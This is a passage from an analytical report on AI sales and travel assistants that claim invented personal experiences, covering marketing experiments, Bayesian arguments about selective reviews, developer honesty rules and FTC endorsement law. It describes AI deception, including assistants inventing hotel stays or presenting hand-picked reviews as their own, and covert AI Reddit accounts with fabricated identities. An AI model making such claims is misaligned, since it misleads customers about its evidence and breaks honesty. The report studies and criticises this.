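Baek and colleagues illustrate the difference with two descriptions of a beach. One mentions white sand and blue water, and the other says the beach "caresses your feet". The second describes a bodily sensation without stating that ChatGPT has felt it, and many customers would read it as decoration. An operator may therefore be able to get some of the vividness of a first-hand account without claiming that the assistant has visited.

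In another experiment by Baek and colleagues, figurative language raised interest less when the advice came from a human travel agent than when it came from ChatGPT. They had predicted this because people suspect an agent, but not ChatGPT, of wanting to sell something. If so, an assistant has an advantage over a human salesperson that works against the word-of-machine effect. A travel company's own assistant might not have this advantage, because customers know the company has trips to sell.

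Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT personalized and humorous recommendations*, found something similar with advice on visiting Paris. In three experiments with 152, 165 and 172 people, personalised answers from ChatGPT made people more willing to go than humorous ones did. In a fourth, with 240 people, the difference was not significant when the researchers said the adviser was human. So people may pay more attention to style when they believe a machine is writing. But tailored advice differs from jokes in content as well as tone, and both groups of travel researchers measured what people said they would like to do, not what they booked.

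A more human appearance has mixed effects. Virtual influencers are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. *What Drives Virtual Influencer's Impact?* (2023) reports that showing one with a companion makes it seem more real, which raises trust and engagement. In *Sponsored by a robot?*, an experiment with 293 people, viewers found more human-seeming virtual influencers eerier but also more attractive and authentic.

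None of these experiments tested the effect of a claimed experience on its own. An assistant can be warm, funny or lifelike without saying that it has been anywhere. A stated taste, such as the Tokyo robot's claim to like whatever food the customer had just named, falls between a lifelike manner and a claimed experience, and the experiments did not test its effect separately either.

### Influencers who claim to taste and touch

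Influencer marketing comes closest to a direct test, because influencers make a living by talking about products they say they use. In *How Sensory Language Shapes Influencer's Impact*, Cascio Rizzo, Berger and colleagues (2023) showed 291 people an Instagram advertisement in which a human influencer promoted peanut butter. In one version, she told followers to "put" it on bread and called the result "great". In the other, she told them to "spread" it and "crumble" coconut flakes on top, and called the result "juicy".

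The sensory version made people more convinced that she really used the peanut butter (4.46 versus 3.75 on a seven-point scale). It also raised their stated likelihood of buying the peanut butter from 2.88 to 3.51, about a third of a standard deviation. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues argue that the belief produced the rise, because someone who calls food juicy has presumably tasted it, and someone who uses a product seems more sincere when praising it. A seller would hope for the same response to an assistant's claim of experience.

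Saying outright that the influencer had used the product did not work in a later experiment with 292 people. Half the advertisements opened with "Here's how I do it", which was meant to make this clear.

| Version of the advertisement | Belief that she uses it | Likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 4.11 | 3.18 |
| Plain words, "Here's how I do it" | 4.41 | 2.98 |
| Sensory words | 5.11 | 4.47 |
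| Sensory words, "Here's how I do it" | 4.03 | 2.97 |

Cascio Rizzo and colleagues conclude that sensory words stop mattering once people know that the influencer uses the product. If so, both versions with the extra sentence should have done about as well as the sensory version without it, but they did about as badly as the plain version without it. The extra sentence may have sounded like a sales script or been too vague to convince anyone that she used the product. Either way, customers responded better when experience was implied than when it was stated, so an operator can't assume that "I use it myself" will help, even when a human says it.

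People know that a virtual influencer can't taste or touch anything. In *Making Sense?*, Zhou, Yan and Jiang (2023) tested how much this matters. They created an influencer called Rico and introduced it to some participants as a human and to others as a digital character. The digital version's picture was made from the human version's photo, and people in pretests found the two about equally attractive and trustworthy. Rico then recommended something by appealing to one of the senses, for example by saying that everything at a restaurant "LOOKS" great or "TASTES" great. The scores below show how willing people were to book, eat or buy, on a scale from 1 to 7.

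| Product and sample | What Rico praised | Virtual Rico | Human Rico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, 982 people | Look | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| | Sound | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| | Touch | 3.06 | 3.75 |
| | Smell | 2.86 | 3.64 |
| | Taste | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Restaurant, 387 people | Look | 3.92 | 3.77 |
| | Taste | 3.05 | 4.34 |
| T-shirt, 589 people | No sense mentioned | 2.31 | 2.09 |
| | Look | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| | Touch | 1.97 | 2.56 |

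People were less willing to buy from the virtual Rico than from the human one when Rico praised how something felt, smelled or tasted, but there was no clear difference when Rico praised how it looked or sounded. For the restaurant's food, the gap was 1.29 points, more than three-quarters of a standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to people finding it hard to imagine a digital character tasting food, which makes them doubt that it can.

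The experiments mainly compared the virtual Rico with the human one. A seller that has already decided to use an assistant has a different choice to make, which is whether the assistant should claim an experience. The T-shirt experiment comes closest to testing this. Describing how the shirt felt raised willingness to buy by 0.47 points for the human Rico and lowered it by 0.34 for the virtual one. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the human's gain looks fairly convincing from the published figures. The virtual Rico's loss is borderline, since a gap that large would turn up about 6% of the time if the claim had no effect. But such large changes in opposite directions would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

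Zhou and colleagues also ran real advertisements for sleep headphones on a shopping site for 48 hours. When the ad described how the headphones felt, 0.70% of the people who saw the virtual influencer clicked, compared with 2.00% of those who saw the human. When it described the sound, the rates were 1.58% for the virtual influencer and 1.10% for the human, a difference that could easily be chance. The test reached 6,522 people but produced only 89 clicks, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, the same pattern appeared among people who were shopping and did not know they were in an experiment.

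The penalty depends on whether people believe a machine could have the experience it claims. In a final experiment with 379 people, some participants first read a news article about electronic skin, a hypothetical technology that would let virtual influencers feel what they touch. Among those who read about something else, the virtual Rico's praise for the feel of a T-shirt scored 2.91, compared with 3.89 for the human's. Among those who read about the skin, the virtual Rico's praise scored 3.59, compared with 3.41 for the human's.

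These results may not fully apply to a shopping assistant. Rico posted a message and couldn't answer questions, and a customer who has chatted with an assistant for ten minutes may react differently. *The Catalytic Effect of Sensory Language*, a paper on virtual hosts who sell products in live video, calls the evidence on their use of sensory words inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues also told participants plainly that the virtual Rico was a digital character. An assistant with a human name and no such notice might benefit from the same words as the human Rico did.

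### Invented lives on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there for months as an experiment. Some accounts used invented identities and experiences, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

The researchers counted "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds. In a draft, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Forum members had not consented to take part, and after the protests the researchers agreed to withhold the work. They never published it in a journal.

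Even if the draft's findings are accurate, they are weak evidence about shopping. The draft compared AI comments with human ones, but did not test whether a comment with an invented past persuades more than the same comment without one. The AI accounts may have been more persuasive because they argued well, wrote at length or adapted to the person they were answering. Giving a delta also involves no money, and changing one's mind about a political question is very different from paying for a hotel room.

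### The missing experiment

No study appears to have given customers the same recommendation in three forms, as an invented claim, a claim derived from reviews and an attributed report, and then recorded what they chose. Research on conversational recommenders, which suggest items through dialogue, has mostly measured other outcomes. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 user studies and found that 18 measured satisfaction and that most relied on surveys after the conversation.

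The experiment would not be difficult to build. Participants could spend a real voucher at one of five restaurants, after an assistant had recommended one drawn at random. The assistant would describe that restaurant in one of four ways:

| Version | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | "The grilled sardines are very good, but the room is noisy." |
| Attributed report | "A reviewer who ate there in May loved the grilled sardines but found the room noisy." |
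| Review-derived claim | "When I ate there in May, I loved the grilled sardines but found the room noisy." |
| Invented claim | "When I ate there in May, I loved the lemon tart but found the terrace chilly." |

The most important comparison is between the attributed report and the review-derived claim, because they contain the same details and differ only in who is said to have eaten the sardines. If customers follow both equally often, an operator loses nothing by naming the reviewer. The attributed report should mention only one reviewer, since "dozens of guests" would be more persuasive simply because of the number. Comparing the attributed report with the plain recommendation would show whether customers care about anyone's experience.

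A study should test invented claims of experience separately from claims based on reviews. The two can sound alike, so any difference in their effect on choice must come from the details. The study would need many restaurants and many generated descriptions, or the result might depend on how people feel about a particular dish. It should also include bad restaurants and ask customers afterwards how the meal was. An invented visit, unlike a real review, contains no information about the food, so the harm from invention may appear in how customers rate the meal rather than in which restaurant they choose.

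Half the participants should learn at the start that the assistant is an AI, and the other half should see only a human name. Rico's results suggest that an experience claim could lose customers in one group and gain them in the other, so the average across both might be near zero.

That requires a large sample. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. One sentence will probably have a smaller effect. If 27% of customers chose the recommended restaurant after a plain recommendation, the researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 32%. Eight groups would require more than 10,000 people, and reliably comparing the two halves would require even more.

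The Zurich researchers' mistake is easy to avoid. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and told them the truth at the end. Researchers running a restaurant experiment could recruit the same way and then, before anyone spends the voucher, explain that the assistant never ate at the restaurant and let customers choose again.

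## Why the claim misleads, and the case for allowing it

An experience claim can mislead a customer even if it doesn't lead to a sale. When a friend says "I went to that restaurant and loved it", the listener believes that the friend went there, and also assumes that the friend can tell good food from bad, could have been disappointed, and isn't passing on the one good report out of ten. These are all reasons to take the advice, and some or all of them are false when an assistant says the same sentence.

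| What the customer gathers | Invented claim | Review-derived claim |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker paid a visit | False | False of the assistant, true of a reviewer |
| The speaker can judge the place | False | False of the assistant, probably true of the reviewer |
| The speaker was free to dislike it | False if the operator requires praise | Same for the assistant, but the reviewer was free |
| Nobody picked the report for being favourable | False if the operator requires praise | False if the operator or model picked a good review |

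A model that invents visits by imitation, without being told to recommend anything, may sometimes claim to have hated a restaurant. It was free, in a sense, to dislike the place, but it never ate there. The entry on judgement also needs a qualification, because a language model has read a great deal about restaurants and may be good at predicting which one a customer will enjoy. That is a real skill, but it is different from having tasted the food, which the assistant claims to have done.

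When an assistant retells a hand-picked review in the first person, it also hides the fact that the review was selected. A customer who reads a quoted review knows that others exist and may wonder what they are like. If the assistant presents the visit as its own, there seems to be only one experience to report, so the customer has no reason to ask about other reviews.

### How much a favourable report is worth

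Suppose half of all restaurants are good and half are mediocre. Visitors like a good one 80% of the time and a mediocre one 50% of the time. Before hearing anything, a customer should think a restaurant has a 50% chance of being good. Then one honest visitor reports having liked it.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if the place is good than if it is not. Here it is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. To use it, the customer works with odds, the probability that the place is good divided by the probability that it isn't:

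odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The odds rise from 1 to 1.6, which is a probability of 1.6 / 2.6, or 0.62. The change is small because half the visitors to mediocre restaurants also go home happy. The customer would have learned more from an honest complaint, which has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and lowers the probability to 0.29.

If an assistant, instead of the visitor, tells a happy story about whatever restaurant it has to recommend, the customer will hear the story whether the place is good or mediocre. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.5 however vivid the story is.

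Basing the story on a hand-picked review hardly helps. Among 50 reviews of a mediocre restaurant, at least one is almost certain to be favourable, since the chance that all 50 visitors disliked it is about one in a quadrillion. Finding one happy customer is therefore essentially no evidence that the restaurant is good. A hand-picked review is informative only when reviews are very scarce. With three reviews, a good restaurant has at least one favourable review 99% of the time and a mediocre one 88% of the time, so finding one would raise the probability that the restaurant is good to 0.53.

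Counting all the reviews is far more informative. If *k* of 50 independent reviews are favourable, the likelihood ratio is 1.6^*k* × 0.4^(50−*k*).

| What the customer learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the place is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.50 |
| One honest favourable report | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| A story the assistant would tell anyway | 1 | 0.50 |
| 36 of 50 reviews are favourable | About 60 | 0.98 |
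| 30 of 50 reviews are favourable | About 0.015 | 0.01 |

In the last row, 30 favourable reviews out of 50 suggest a mediocre restaurant, even though they are a clear majority. A good restaurant would get about 40 and a mediocre one about 25, and the evidence favours a good restaurant only above about 33. An assistant could truthfully draw a delighted "I loved it" from one of those 30 reviews, and the customer would not know that the full set strongly suggests the restaurant is mediocre.

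Real restaurants don't come in two kinds with known rates, so nobody should expect such near-certainty from 50 reviews. Reviews are also less informative when they aren't independent, for example when the owner's friends wrote ten of them. But the ranking of the rows doesn't depend on the exact figures.

A customer who believes one invented story puts the probability at 0.62 instead of 0.5, which is a modest error. The error grows with more stories. Someone who hears such stories from five assistants and treats them as reports from five independent diners would put it at 0.91, when the correct figure is still 0.5.

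False claims of experience also harm honest speakers by making their reports less useful to everybody, including people who never speak to an assistant. Suppose a customer reads a favourable first-person report online and thinks a real diner and a machine that praises everything are equally likely to have written it. A good restaurant would then receive such a report with probability 0.9 (the average of 0.8 and 1) and a mediocre one with probability 0.75. The ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.2, and the report raises the probability that the restaurant is good only to 0.55.

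### Shoko's recommendation, and what true details add

A random draw decided which of two sights in Tokyo Shoko recommended, and Shoko would have described a happy visit to whichever one was drawn. The recommendation and the favourable verdict in the story therefore each have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that neither is evidence of which sight is better. The organisers had a good reason to use the draw, because it let them measure persuasion separately from the merits of the sights.

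Customers' preferences still moved towards the sight Shoko recommended. Some of that movement was probably sensible, because customers may have learned from Shoko's facts and answers which sight suited their family better. But they had no good reason to trust Shoko's choice or its claim of a happy visit. A real travel agency would not draw lots, but it might recommend whichever hotel pays it the highest commission. If commission is unrelated to quality, that recommendation is just as uninformative as the draw.

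An assistant's story based on reviews can include true details even when its verdict is worthless. Suppose half the hotels in a town have a pool. An assistant working from reviews mentions a pool in 60% of its stories about hotels that have one and, by mistake, in 2% of its stories about those that don't. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 30, so the customer can be 97% sure that the hotel has a pool. If the assistant invents its stories without any information about the hotel, it mentions pools equally often whether or not the hotel has one, so the customer learns nothing from the mention.

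That is a real advantage of review-derived claims over invented ones, but customers can't fully use it because the two sound alike and one story can mix them. Invented claims can also contain true details if the model learned about a famous hotel in training.

The false "I" and the worthless verdict are separate faults. An assistant could pick one review at random, good or bad, and retell it as its own experience. If it reports a pleasant meal, the customer is right to conclude 0.62, just as with an honest visitor, despite being wrong about who ate there. Such an assistant would do less harm than one that quotes real reviewers but only the happy ones. Saying "I" still wouldn't make it more accurate, since "one reviewer enjoyed it" gives the same evidence and lets the customer ask about the others.

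### Choosing which truth to tell

Quoting only happy reviewers is a well-studied problem. Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, turned it into an experiment. They paired people at random and anonymously, and made one of each pair an expert and the other a decision-maker. The pair played ten rounds, each about a different hotel:

1. The expert sees seven reviews of the hotel with their scores.
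2. The expert sends one of these reviews to the decision-maker, without its score.
3. The decision-maker chooses between the hotel and staying at home, which has a fixed payoff.
4. If she chooses the hotel, her payoff depends on one of the seven scores, drawn at random.

The expert earns more the more often the decision-maker chooses the hotel. Every review is real, so the expert cannot lie and can mislead only by selecting which reviews to show.

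Suppose a hotel's seven reviews give it scores of 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 10, and staying at home is as good as a hotel stay scored 7. The average score is 6.4, so the decision-maker should stay at home. If the expert sends her the review that gave it a 10, and she takes it as typical, she will go to the hotel. Nothing in the review is false, but she has treated the best of seven reviews as if it were picked at random.

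The listener can defend herself against selective reporting, and still learn from the true reports she receives, if she knows how the expert chooses them. In the restaurant example, an enthusiastic review that she knows is the best of seven leaves her estimate at 0.50, because a mediocre place can almost always supply one. An unfavourable review would be strong evidence against the place, since it would mean that all seven visitors were unhappy.

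An expert who advises the same person repeatedly has some reason for restraint because, as Apel and colleagues point out, the choice of review affects the expert's reputation in later rounds as well as the current decision. A weekly user of a restaurant app may likewise learn to discount its praise. Someone who books one holiday a year has far fewer chances to learn, and even frequent customers learn slowly, because a single stay is a noisy test of the advice. At the hotel above, two stays in seven would score 8 or 10, and those guests would probably think the advice had been good.

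Apel and colleagues also ran versions in which experts sent scores instead of text. They compared behaviour in both versions with the equilibrium of a simplified game, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. To their surprise, behaviour was closer to the equilibrium when experts sent text. This suggests that readers of reviews are not hopelessly naive about an expert's motives, though behaviour may still have been far from the equilibrium, and the result doesn't show that decision-makers did well.

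An assistant that attributes its reports can mislead in the same way. "A guest called it the best hotel of her life" can be true and correctly attributed but still badly misleading. But the decision-maker in the game at least knows that somebody else chose the review, so she can ask herself why that person sent it.

### The case for allowing it

None of this settles whether assistants should be forbidden to claim personal experience. People accept many untruths in commerce and enjoy some of them, and there are serious arguments that an assistant's travel stories are among the harmless ones.

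One argument for allowing the claim is that customers know machines don't travel, so nobody is deceived. The experiments with Rico gave this some support, because praise of a taste or texture worked less well from a digital character. Inexperience with machines may not make people gullible. In the survey by Gros and colleagues, people over 50 and people who rarely used voice assistants tended to be more sceptical, rating machines' lines as less possible. But only 12% of the respondents were 50 or older, and everyone was told in the instructions that the speaker was a machine.

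But knowing that an assistant is a machine corrects only the belief that it visited the restaurant. A customer who knows it has never eaten anything can still be misled about the food, because they will naturally take "I loved the sardines" to mean that people who ate there loved them. That conclusion is baseless if the assistant invented the claim, and exaggerated if the claim comes from a hand-picked review.

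A better defence is that the persona is a fiction, and fiction isn't lying. Gros and colleagues open their paper with Elektro, a robot that Westinghouse showed at the 1939 World's Fair. Elektro would say it wanted a cigarette, and an attendant would put one in its mouth and light it. They also mention a more recent dialogue agent that played Mount Everest. An agent playing a mountain isn't lying when it describes the mountain's past. OpenAI (2025) applies the same principle in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. If a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, supplying them is not a lie, because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth".

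The principle is right, but it counts against most travel stories, because customers at a travel counter do expect the truth about prices, opening hours and whether the museum is any good. The assistant gives this information in the same voice as the story of its visit, and nothing signals which sentences are fact and which are fiction. Mount Everest's name makes clear that it isn't human. An operator who wants fiction could likewise give its assistant an obviously non-human persona, such as a talking suitcase. Customers would understand the suitcase's memories of Lisbon as a joke, although they might still take its opinion of the hotel seriously.

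The last defence is that warmth is part of the service. A good shop assistant says "ooh, I love that one" without thinking it over, and few customers would prefer someone colder. Strict honesty about being a machine can also be tiresome. In one example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a sad user asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI marks down a reply that the assistant is sad too, because it pretends to have feelings. It also marks down a reply reciting that the assistant is a language model without feelings, as unnatural and unsympathetic. The approved answer is that the assistant is chugging along as always but would rather hear about the user.

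That example shows that an assistant may speak loosely about itself, but also that it can be warm without a false history. The approved reply is friendly and invents nothing that the user might rely on. A travel assistant can be equally friendly by saying that the courtyard sounds lovely and that several guests slept well there. A defender can fairly argue that "I slept so well there" may be warmer still, but the extra warmth comes from an intimacy that the customer would probably value less after learning that the assistant never stayed there.

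### The case against it

Critics call the general worry "dishonest anthropomorphism". Gros and colleagues, citing Kaminski and colleagues (2016) and Leong and Selinger (2019), use the term for machines that "exploit instinctive reactions to build false trust or deceptively persuade". People respond to a face, a voice and a life story before they have thought about what is behind them. A seller who adds a life story to trigger that response is bypassing the customer's judgement.

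Gros and colleagues note that some critics, including Turkle and Bryson, have argued fairly generally that displays of human likeness can be inauthentic and dishonest. That charge is too broad, because it also casts suspicion on Shoko's bow, uniform and silicone skin, and on most of what designers do to make machines pleasant to use. Philosophers disagree about which of these displays are acceptable. The objection to experience claims doesn't depend on settling that disagreement, because unlike a uniform, a claim to have visited a museum implies first-hand evidence about it.

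The next objection is that some customers do not know they are talking to a machine. Gros and colleagues distinguish explicit deception, where a machine fails to admit what it is when asked, from implicit deception, where it talks as a human would. An assistant called Maya that describes its stay in Lisbon may never deny being a machine, and a customer with a quick question may never ask. Some customers are children. For a customer who believes that Maya is a person, everything in the table at the start of this section is false, and nothing prompts them to interpret it differently.

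An operator's best reply is that this calls for a notice, not a ban. If the problem is that some customers think Maya is human, the operator can tell them that it isn't. Experiments are needed to find out whether such labels correct that belief, but even if they always did, customers would still have reason to think that somebody loved the sardines.

The most important objection is that this fiction exists to sell something. A novelist also makes up journeys, but readers buy a novel for the story, whereas a travel company makes up a journey to sell a hotel room. If the room is bad, the customer bears the loss, and the company that chose the story still gets the money.

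Advertisers can answer that selling has long used fiction. Cartoon animals have recommended breakfast cereal for generations, and actors in commercials praise coffee they may never drink at home. If fiction in selling were wrong in itself, most advertising would have to stop. The comparison is partly fair, but viewers expect a pitch from an advertisement, while customers ask an assistant for advice. They tell it their budget, their plans and what their children like, and they expect the answer to serve them. They can also ask it follow-up questions, which they can't do with a commercial. If a customer asks whether the room was really quiet, the assistant has to either drop the story or invent more of it.

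The case for allowing experience claims justifies much of what personas do. A name, a cheerful manner, a supposed fondness for trains and a mountain's reminiscences don't change the customer's evidence about what is on sale. The case fails for claims about the thing on sale itself. A useful test is whether customers would have reason to reconsider their choice if they learned that a sentence was made up. Anyone who had counted Maya's stay in the hotel's favour would have reason to reconsider on learning that Maya never slept there, but not on learning that Maya isn't really cheerful. Consumer law has its own tests of deception, which apply whether or not philosophers agree.

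An assistant that attributes a report to its source can describe the same courtyard and the same quiet room without falsely claiming personal experience. This gives an operator nearly everything it may legitimately want from the claim. The arguments about fiction and warmth would only have to justify what is left, and they don't seem strong enough to do that.

### What developers' rules permit

Companies that train models have to take a position on these claims because operators constantly ask for personas. The companies' rules have moved from specific prohibitions towards general principles of honesty.

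Sparrow, a research chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, belongs to the earlier approach. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave it 23 rules and trained it on people's judgements of whether it had broken them. Some of the rules barred it from pretending to have a body, or a human identity or life history. Those rules cover claims of personal experience almost exactly, because "I stayed there in May" and "this is my first day on the job" both require a body and a past. People who tried to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded 8% of the time.

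OpenAI's 2025 Spec instead starts from a general rule headed "Do not lie", which prohibits false statements, including white lies, and deliberate silence about facts that would materially change what the user believes. An assistant that turned reviews into a claim like Shoko's would break the rule twice, by saying it had visited and by leaving out the bad reviews.

However, the rule is a default. An operator, which the Spec calls a developer, can override it, but only by explicit instruction. In the Spec's example, a company names its bot Fred and tells it to deflect if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4. The approved reply is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot. OpenAI says models should comply with such requests "without trying to police the truth", and adds that misleading others with a model's output may break its separate usage policies.

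For personas with a past, it matters whether the operator has given explicit or only implied permission to invent experiences. If an operator writes only that Maya has been a travel writer for ten years, and a customer asks about Lisbon, the operator has not told the model to make up a trip, so on a strict reading it should not. If the operator writes "describe your own visit to the hotel", as LINE in effect did, the default no longer applies and the model may tell the story. The only remaining check is whether OpenAI enforces its usage policies against the operator. Fred is also a mild case, because the lie is about which company's model it runs on. That doesn't give the user a false reason to buy anything, and Fred admits to being a bot.

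Another rule in the 2025 Spec forbids the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. The rule doesn't clearly stop a sales assistant from hand-picking reviews, because an operator's wish to fill hotel rooms is not the model's own agenda.

The same document came close to addressing experience claims directly. It said the assistant should not pretend to be human or to have feelings, and it described the strangeness of having vast knowledge "without first-hand human experience". Both passages were in the chapter on style, and OpenAI has since cut most of its detailed style guidance, so they may no longer apply.

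That change came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the Spec now groups its guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An invented hotel stay violates this value because it is a false claim about what the model has done. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" two months earlier.

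Operators should check the new wording before relying on the old permissions, but the approach has probably not changed much. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A sales persona with a travel history would be a good hard case to add.

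Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, is stricter about what an operator can change. The version published in January 2026 does not include honesty in its list of absolute rules, but treats it as almost one. Claude should basically never tell lies, even white lies, or mislead people through technically true statements or selective framing. An operator may give Claude a different name and personality and have it keep some matters confidential, but may not have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or deceive users against their interests.

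The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so role-play that the user has set up is not lying. This matters for the argument about personas because at a travel counter the operator, not the customer, sets up the role-play, and the customer may not know about it. Under these rules, Claude could play a cheerful guide called Maya but should not tell a customer that Maya had stayed at the hotel, even if the operator asked for it. OpenAI's 2025 rules would have left that decision to the operator's explicit instructions.

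Both companies are describing how they want their models to behave, and actual behaviour falls short. When OpenAI measured how consistently its models follow its Spec as a whole, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so the rate for invented experiences could be much better or worse, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The results still show that an operator can't treat a published rule as a guarantee.

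These rules also do not cover every assistant. An operator can download an open-weight model and train it to claim any past the operator chooses. The developer may have no usage policy that forbids this, in which case the law is the main outside limit on what the assistant tells customers.

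## Laws on false endorsements and testimonials

Consumer law applies to an assistant's sales talk regardless of what the model's developer permits. Suppose a hotel's booking assistant tells a customer, "I stayed here in May and slept wonderfully." No regulator or court appears to have ruled on an assistant's claim to have used what it recommends. The law is much more settled on human endorsers and on businesses that make false statements about what they sell. Most of the doubt is about whether a machine's remark counts as an endorsement or a review, which affects the penalty more than whether the hotel has done something wrong.

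### The American test of deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to show that the business meant to deceive anyone or that most customers would be misled. In its answers to advertisers' questions, the FTC puts the threshold at "a significant minority" of consumers.

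The assistant's sentence expressly claims that the speaker stayed at the hotel and slept well, and both claims are false. The hotel's obvious defence is that reasonable customers know software doesn't sleep. That defence is weak if the chat window shows a human name and photograph, and stronger if it plainly labels the assistant as an AI.

Even a customer who knows that an AI wrote the sentence may take it to mean that guests sleep well at the hotel. The hotel needs evidence for that implied claim, as for any other claim about its rooms. If noise from a nightclub below keeps guests awake, the sentence is deceptive no matter who the customer thinks is speaking. If the rooms are quiet, whether the sentence is deceptive depends on the invented stay.

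The 1983 statement presumes that express claims, such as the one about the invented stay, are material, because a business seldom makes claims that it thinks customers will ignore. The hotel could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that no experiment has isolated the effect of an assistant's experience claim, and that the virtual influencer Rico seemed to lose customers by praising how things felt or tasted. But it is up to the hotel to rebut the presumption, so this gap in the research counts against it. A good night's sleep is also nearly all that a hotel sells, so a court would probably find the claim material.

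The FTC struggles to get money from businesses under Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's quickest way of recovering customers' losses. As the FTC (2024) explains, it now has to win an administrative order, wait for any appeal to finish, and then prove in a separate court case that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If a business breaks a specific FTC rule, however, the agency can go straight to court for refunds and can also seek civil penalties. The FTC's ability to get money therefore depends largely on whether its rule on reviews and testimonials covers the assistant's sentence.

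### What the Endorsement Guides require of an endorser

Before it had that rule, the FTC relied on guidance. Its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how it applies Section 5 to praise that seems to come from someone other than the advertiser. The Guides are not binding law, so the FTC must still prove a violation of Section 5.

Under the Guides, a promotional message is an endorsement if its audience will probably take it as the view or experience of someone "other than the sponsoring advertiser". The same rules apply to testimonials. The endorser only has to "appear to be" a person, group or institution. The FTC added those words in 2023 and explained that they cover virtual influencers, writers of fake reviews and organisations that don't exist. A hotel is therefore not exempt from the Guides just because Maya isn't a real person.

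The hotel has a better argument in the words "other than the sponsoring advertiser", because its assistant speaks for the hotel. In one of the Guides' examples, an announcer praises a painkiller on behalf of its maker. The announcer is not an endorser, because they don't claim to speak from personal experience or to give their own opinion.

In another example, an actor presents a home exercise machine. The actor is endorsing the machine if they call it the most effective one they have ever tried, even if they are reading from a script, but not if they only explain which muscles it exercises and how much it costs.

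An assistant that lists a hotel's facilities resembles the announcer in the FTC's examples, while one that says "I stayed here in May" resembles the actor who has tried the machine. This is an inference, since none of the examples involves a chatbot, but the FTC distinguishes the two cases by personal experience, which the assistant falsely claims.

An endorser who claims to use a product must be a "bona fide user" of it. If a radio presenter says they enjoy making coffee with a certain machine in the morning, but has only used it at the manufacturer's demonstration, the advertisement is deceptive. A language model can't be a bona fide user of any product.

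Lawyers have drawn the same conclusion about virtual influencers. Nolan, in *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*, distinguishes those that act as endorsers from mere spokespersons. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025) notes that a virtual influencer can't use a product. The National Law Review even rules out "I love this coffee!" and attributes this position to the FTC. It is safer to treat the position as a consequence of the bona fide user requirement than as a separate rule about machines.

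The wording an operator chooses therefore changes what the hotel has to prove.

| What the assistant says | Likely treatment under the Guides | What the hotel needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The rooms face a quiet courtyard." | The hotel's own claim | Evidence that it is true |
| "I stayed here in May and slept wonderfully." | An endorsement by an apparent guest or employee | A speaker who really stayed there, which it doesn't have |
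| "A guest who stayed in May slept wonderfully." | An endorsement by that guest | A real guest, a fair account of the stay, and probably evidence that guests generally sleep well |
| "I'm a suitcase, and I slept wonderfully in the wardrobe." | Probably an obvious fiction, so not an endorsement | Evidence for any factual claim that customers still take from it |

The last row is based on an example of a television commercial in which two shoppers chat about detergent. The FTC considers this an "obviously fictional dramatization" and not an endorsement.

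If a real guest wrote, "Stayed in May, slept wonderfully", and the assistant retells this as its own experience, the hotel's position is somewhat better than with an invented stay. Advertisers may paraphrase an endorser, and the FTC accepts that an actor may portray a real person who gave a testimonial, so the hotel could argue that its assistant is playing the guest.

An advertiser that presents people as actual consumers must either use actual consumers or clearly disclose that they aren't. An assistant that says "I" as if it had been a customer, without disclosing that it wasn't, does neither. A paraphrase also must not distort the endorser's experience, and a model that combines one guest's quiet room with another guest's afternoon at the pool isn't describing any one guest's experience.

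An assistant that attributes a stay to the guest no longer falsely claims the experience as its own, but the hotel still has duties. A review becomes an endorsement when a business features it in its promotion, even if the reviewer has no connection with the business. The FTC also assumes that customers will take one person's experience of a key feature as typical. It tested the disclaimer "Results not typical", along with a longer version, and found that neither did enough to correct that impression. If most guests complain about the lift, a hotel that repeats one guest's account of a good night may have to say what guests generally report. The FTC's examples involve weight loss and heating bills, which are easier to measure than sleep, so it is unclear how strictly it would apply this requirement to a hotel room.

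### The Consumer Review Rule

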